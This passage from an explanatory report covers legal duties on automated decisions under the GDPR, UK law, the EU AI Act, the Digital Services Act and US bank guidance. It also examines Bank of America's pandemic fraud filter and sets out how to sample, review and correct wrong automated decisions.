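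The count has to start again whenever the company changes the agent's instructions or the AI model behind it, because earlier checks provide little evidence about the new version. A second AI agent could check far more than 300 cases a day, but Bengio and colleagues warn that people may struggle to verify oversight once AI systems carry it out. People therefore have to keep checking a random sample from the original records, even if the second agent finds nothing wrong for months.

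## Legal duties and the correction of wrong decisions

When a person checks a random sample of a system's decisions, European and British law treats the unchecked decisions as automated, however good the sampling is, because the person played no part in them. The law imposes extra duties when such a decision seriously affects someone.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts some automated decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, sets out three conditions for it to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on the person. The court held that Article 22 bans such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains. There are three exceptions:

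- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests;
- she has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent to make a fully automated decision must at least let the person affected request human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions, but the preamble does not itself authorise them. A bank that relies on legal authorisation must therefore identify a specific provision that grants it.

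The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that only its clients made decisions. The court ruled that producing the score counted as the decision, because banks refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. If it hadn't counted, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it hadn't calculated it.

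The same reasoning might apply to the fraud scores that Visa sends to banks. If banks refused nearly every payment above a certain score, Visa might be making the decision. That is less likely if banks weigh the score against their own data and often override it. The ruling was about credit, so courts don't have to apply its reasoning to fraud scores.

The most detailed test of human involvement is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO expects a trained person to consider each decision before it takes effect and to have the authority to change it. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, and neither do spot checks, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. An analyst can meet the test by properly reviewing a held payment, but not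 by copying the system's score.

The rules on automated decisions therefore still apply to a system with human-on-the-loop oversight. TechDispatch, the EU briefing on oversight, lists the belief that such oversight exempts a system as a flawed assumption. The ICO repeated the point in a November 2026 report on advertising. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, the ICO said that oversight takes more than reviewing a campaign's results afterwards.

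### Whether the effect is significant

The ICO's draft directly discusses account freezes and video recommendations, but not refused payments. Those fall under its general test, which is how far a decision affects things like someone's finances, housing or access to essential services.

| Decision | Similarly significant? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a £12 lunch payment | Rarely | The customer can pay another way |
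| Refusing the £400 phone order | Usually not | She can buy it elsewhere |
| Refusing a rent payment | Possibly | She may fall into arrears |
| Freezing an account | Often | She loses access to her money |
| Recommending one video | Rarely | She can ignore it |
| Steering vulnerable teenagers towards unhealthy eating | Possibly | It may change their behaviour |

The last row is close to one of the ICO's examples, so the rise in crash-diet clips described earlier could count as significant even though a single clip would not. European regulators took a similar view of advertising in draft guidelines from 2017. They thought targeted adverts usually had no significant effect, but gave someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for online gambling as a possible exception, according to Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party publishes guidelines on automated individual decision-making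 and profiling*.

The same refusal can affect two people very differently, and the shop can't tell which buyer needs the phone for work tomorrow. The ICO advises companies that can't tell which customers would be seriously affected to apply the safeguards to everyone. This need not take many staff. The payment company that handles 50,000 payments an hour refuses about 24,000 a day. If 1% of the refused customers asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, six people could handle them.

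### Britain since February 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the UK and reversed its default. Since 5 February 2026, a company may let a system make significant decisions alone unless a specific restriction applies. The company must still tell the person about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and give her access to human intervention.

A decision based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, requires either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law.

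The other restriction, which fraud teams could easily overlook, concerns the legal basis for using personal data. British law now has a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime, for which a company can use personal data without weighing its own interests against the customer's. But a company that relies on this list can't let the system make significant decisions alone. A bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically needs another legal basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which does require it to weigh the harm to customers.

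The details may change. Ministers can redefine "meaningful human involvement" by regulation, and the ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still forthcoming in November 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027 (Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*).

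### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs of malfunction;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

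Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so human-on-the-loop oversight can satisfy it. The company that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most fraud detection falls outside this duty. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including the assessment of people's creditworthiness, but that entry expressly excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. The exception depends on the purpose, so if a bank also used its fraud score to decide who gets a loan, that use would probably count as high-risk. Annex III doesn't list ordinary video or shopping recommenders either, though a system that targets job adverts may fall under its employment entry.

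The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year moved them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, though separate rules apply to public authorities. The amendments also put the EU's AI Office in charge of supervising AI built into very large online platforms.

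The AI Act's exception for fraud detection doesn't affect the GDPR. A bank's automatic freeze can therefore be a restricted decision under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the AI Act's oversight duty doesn't apply to the model behind it.

### Large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders directly. All but the smallest online platforms have to explain the main factors that determine what users see, along with any options for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

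- offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed;
- assess the serious risks their systems create, every year and before any change likely to have a critical effect on those risks;
- reduce the risks, if necessary by changing the recommender;
- undergo an independent audit every year.

A teenager whose feed fills with crash-diet clips has no single decision to appeal. The platform should instead catch the problem in its risk assessment, which must cover harm to children and to users' mental and physical health.

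Creators have more individual rights. If a platform removes or demotes a clip because it breaks the rules, it must tell the creator why and whether software made the decision. The creator then has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't settle the complaint by automated means alone. These rules would help the creator of a first-aid clip that a filter had wrongly demoted, but they don't apply to a clip that ranks low only because few people are likely to watch it.

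The European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025 it provisionally found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram didn't let users explain themselves or submit evidence. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading account checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, but not for its recommender. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its highly personalised recommender, autoplay and endless scrolling. TikTok rejected the finding. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that companies can answer, so neither the appeals finding nor the TikTok finding established what the law requires.

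### Guidance for American banks

The US has no federal counterpart to Article 22. Banks there must follow laws on particular products, and regulators publish guidance on managing models. On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

The new text describes ongoing monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. How often a bank should check depends on the type of model, how much the bank relies on it and when new data become available. A monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems. The guidance separately recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, and adjusting or rebuilding the model if errors stay outside the bank's own limits. It offers no method for making this comparison on payments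 that the model refused, so a bank would still need something like a let-through sample.

The guidance is not binding. It states that regulators won't criticise a bank for not complying, although they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is more cautious, stating that non-compliance "alone" won't bring criticism. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

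It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and expects banks to choose suitable controls for them. It therefore covers a conventional fraud model but not an AI agent that closes the cases it flags. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national banks' regulator, said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems.

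Fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them are also excluded. The 2011 guidance did not expressly exclude them, according to Management Solutions' *SR 26-2 revised guide on MRM*. Such rules can still cause serious harm, as a simple filter at Bank of America did.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid cards for 12 American states. Thieves took money from some of the cards, while other criminals obtained benefits and then falsely reported them stolen. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how the bank responded. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

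Until late September 2020, bank staff could check a cardholder's report of an unauthorised payment by comparing the payment's location with her home, looking at cash machine footage or contacting her. Claims surged that summer. From 28 September, the bank ran them through an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim matched any one, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the account, so the cardholder could neither withdraw her benefits nor receive new ones.

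The bank had reason to expect mistakes, because the filter handled the volume of accounts without reviewing each one in detail. An internal presentation that month acknowledged that identifying fraud would require such a review, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

The filter stayed in use until 8 June 2021. According to the order, it wrongly rejected about 188,000 claims, or roughly 740 a day. Many claimants lost access to their benefits for weeks or months. Some missed bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

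#### Signals the bank could have used

The bank could have tested the filter from the start. In late September or early October 2020, it applied the filter to past claims from California and rejected more than 11,000 that it had already investigated and paid. Some of those payments may have gone to criminals. But because the rejections conflicted with its earlier decisions, the bank could have had staff re-examine a random 200 of the claims before acting on any of them. Instead, it took the money back from all the cardholders. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for people who asked.

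Checking a sample of new claims would also have been feasible. If staff had investigated 300 random rejections in the first week, at an hour each, the work would have taken nine people five days. If 10% of the rejections were wrong, they would have found about 30 errors, and the estimated error rate would have had a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The order doesn't include the number of claims the filter rejected correctly, so its real error rate is unknown.

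| Signal | What it would have shown |
|---|---|
| Accounts frozen each day | The filter wasn't freezing accounts as intended from 4 October to 2 December 2020 |
| Rejections that staff later reversed | Some decisions had already proved wrong by mid-December |
| Time each account stayed frozen | People were going without benefits for weeks |
| Waiting time on the claims line | More than an hour on average from September to December |

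The fault in the first row happened to protect customers. For two months, the filter rejected claims but left the accounts open. Around 17 December, the bank froze them all at once, except those where it had changed its decision or a request to reconsider was pending. A chart of daily freezes and daily rejections would have revealed the fault within a day or so, and staff could have used the time to check the rejections.

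The number of complaints would have been a poor guide, because so many people couldn't get through to make one.

#### Why customers couldn't get errors corrected

The bank's rejection letters in California didn't mention that it had also frozen the account. From December 2020, the bank sent a second letter several days after the freeze, but some people never received one.

Cardholders could report theft only by phone, not online or at a branch. They had to reach the main call centre and then wait for a separate claims team, which had fewer than 300 agents for the whole country until the end of September 2020. That team closed at night and on Sundays, although the bank advertised round-the-clock help. Some people spent hours on hold every day for weeks, and some agents wrongly told callers that the state had frozen their accounts.

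The bank then sent most Californians with frozen accounts to the state's employment department to prove their identity. In July 2020, the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week. In August, it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank had met the department dozens of times that summer but didn't warn it about the freezes. Until March 2021, the bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through politicians, lawyers, legal aid groups or the press.

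On 18 March 2021, the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, and let cardholders unblock them by proving their identity to the bank itself. The filter kept rejecting claims for almost three more months.

#### The penalties

The CFPB fined the bank $100 million in July 2022, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. The CFPB found that the bank had treated customers unfairly and broken the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which requires a good-faith investigation before a bank rejects such a claim. The Act restricts automation, although it doesn't refer to it, because running a claim through three indicators wasn't an investigation.

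The order bans Bank of America from rejecting these claims or freezing these accounts solely because of an automated filter. The bank also had to repay the stolen money, compensate people for the time they couldn't access their accounts, and let them claim for larger losses through an independent administrator. The CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A*, puts the harm at hundreds of millions of dollars.

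### A procedure for correcting decisions

Bank of America's customers needed to know what had happened, reach someone who could fix it, and get an answer before the rent was due. Customers who never managed to complain needed the bank to find them. A company can design its procedure for correcting wrong decisions around these needs.

#### Notice

The company should tell the customer what it did, which facts counted against her and how to challenge the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards* (2026), another part of the British draft, says people should learn of a decision and how to challenge it at the same time. If the company freezes an account, the notice should say whether the account can still receive wages or benefits.

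Explanations can also help thieves. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighted its data, calling that a trade secret. In 2025 the EU court confirmed in another case that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of an automated decision's logic and result, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the facts behind a decision but not the formula. The bank can tell a customer that it froze her account because someone used a new device in another city, but it needn't reveal how far away the device had to be.

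Sometimes a bank can't tell a customer about a freeze, because warning a suspected money launderer may be a crime. British rules for police offer a model for such cases. The police may withhold notice of a decision if giving it would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A bank could likewise review every undisclosed freeze without waiting for a complaint.

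#### A person who can reverse the decision

The reviewer should work for the company that made the decision and be able to lift the freeze herself. She needs the original data and anything the customer adds, not just the system's summary. Customers should be able to reach her by phone, online and, if the company has branches, in person, since someone with a frozen account may also be unable to use their phone.

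#### A deadline

British law gives a company one month to respond, or up to three for complex cases. American banks normally have ten business days to investigate a disputed transfer, or longer if they credit the money in the meantime. Both deadlines are too long for a customer who can't buy food. A bank should set its own deadlines according to the harm, perhaps four hours for a frozen main account and two days for a refused purchase.

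The deadline also limits how many accounts the system may freeze. Suppose a bank freezes 200 a day, 60% of the customers appeal, and each review takes 45 minutes. The reviews then take 90 hours of work a day. Ten reviewers, each with seven productive hours a day, can handle about 93 of the 120 appeals, so the backlog grows by 27 a day. After 20 days, a new appeal would wait nearly six days. To keep up, the bank has to hire three more reviewers or cap automatic freezes at about 155 a day.

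The bank also has to decide what to do if it misses the deadline. Lifting every overdue freeze would encourage criminals to flood the queue with appeals. Letting each affected customer withdraw a limited sum, such as £200, would protect honest people from the worst effects while capping the loss to fraud.

#### A search for others

When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should check whether the same rule, data fault or model version affected other people. Suppose the filter froze a customer's account because she had recently moved house, and the same rule froze 1,200 other accounts. The team checks a random sample of 100 and finds that 40 belong to honest customers. It can estimate that the rule wrongly froze about 480 of the 1,200, with a 95% range of roughly 365 to 595.

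The sample has to include people who never appealed. If 30 of the first 50 appeals succeeded, the team couldn't apply that 60% to everyone, because criminals and honest people who didn't understand the letter are both less likely to appeal.

Because the rule's error rate is near 40%, the bank should switch it off and review all 1,200 accounts. If the bank let every customer withdraw £200 during the review, the 720 or so suspect accounts could cost it at most about £144,000. When it finds that an account was wrongly frozen, it should refund any late fees, remove the fraud marker from the customer's record and correct the label. If it has shared its suspicion with other companies, it has to correct what it told them too.

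The ICO also recommends tracking how often reviewers overturn decisions. A rising rate may mean the system is getting worse, but a low rate is weak evidence that the system works well if few people manage to appeal.

### Records for an auditor

An auditor has to be able to reconstruct a decision months later without relying on anyone's memory. The Bank of America order gives a minimum record for each wrongly treated customer: who they were, when they complained, how much money was at stake and how long they lost access to their account. An auditor would need more information to find the cause of the error.

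| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input data as they were at the time, score, model version, rules and thresholds | Why did the system do this? |
| Chance that the case had of entering a sample | Can the error rate be estimated fairly? |
| What a reviewer saw, how long she took and what she decided | Did a person really consider it? |
| Times of the decision, notice, appeal and correction | How long did the customer wait? |
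| Changes to models and thresholds, and who approved them | Who was responsible? |
| Alerts, and what people did about them | Did anyone act on the warning? |
| Searches for similar cases | Did the company find the other victims? |

The company has to save the input data at the moment of the decision. If it keeps only the customer's current address, an auditor can't tell that the filter used the old one.

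The GDPR limits how long a company may hold personal data, so it can't keep everything forever. Payment records should at least outlast the period in which customers can dispute a charge. A video site can't keep full details of 200 million views a day, but it could keep them for a random 0.1%, or 200,000 views, along with every removal, demotion and appeal. For each sampled view, it would save the clips the recommender considered, their scores and the filters it applied.

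An auditor can test whether the fraud system's records are complete by picking 60 frozen accounts at random from the bank's main ledger and looking for the matching records. She shouldn't start from the system's own log, since a decision missing from the log would never come up. If all 60 accounts have records, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of freezes lack one. If some records are missing, she should check whether those customers ever received a notice.
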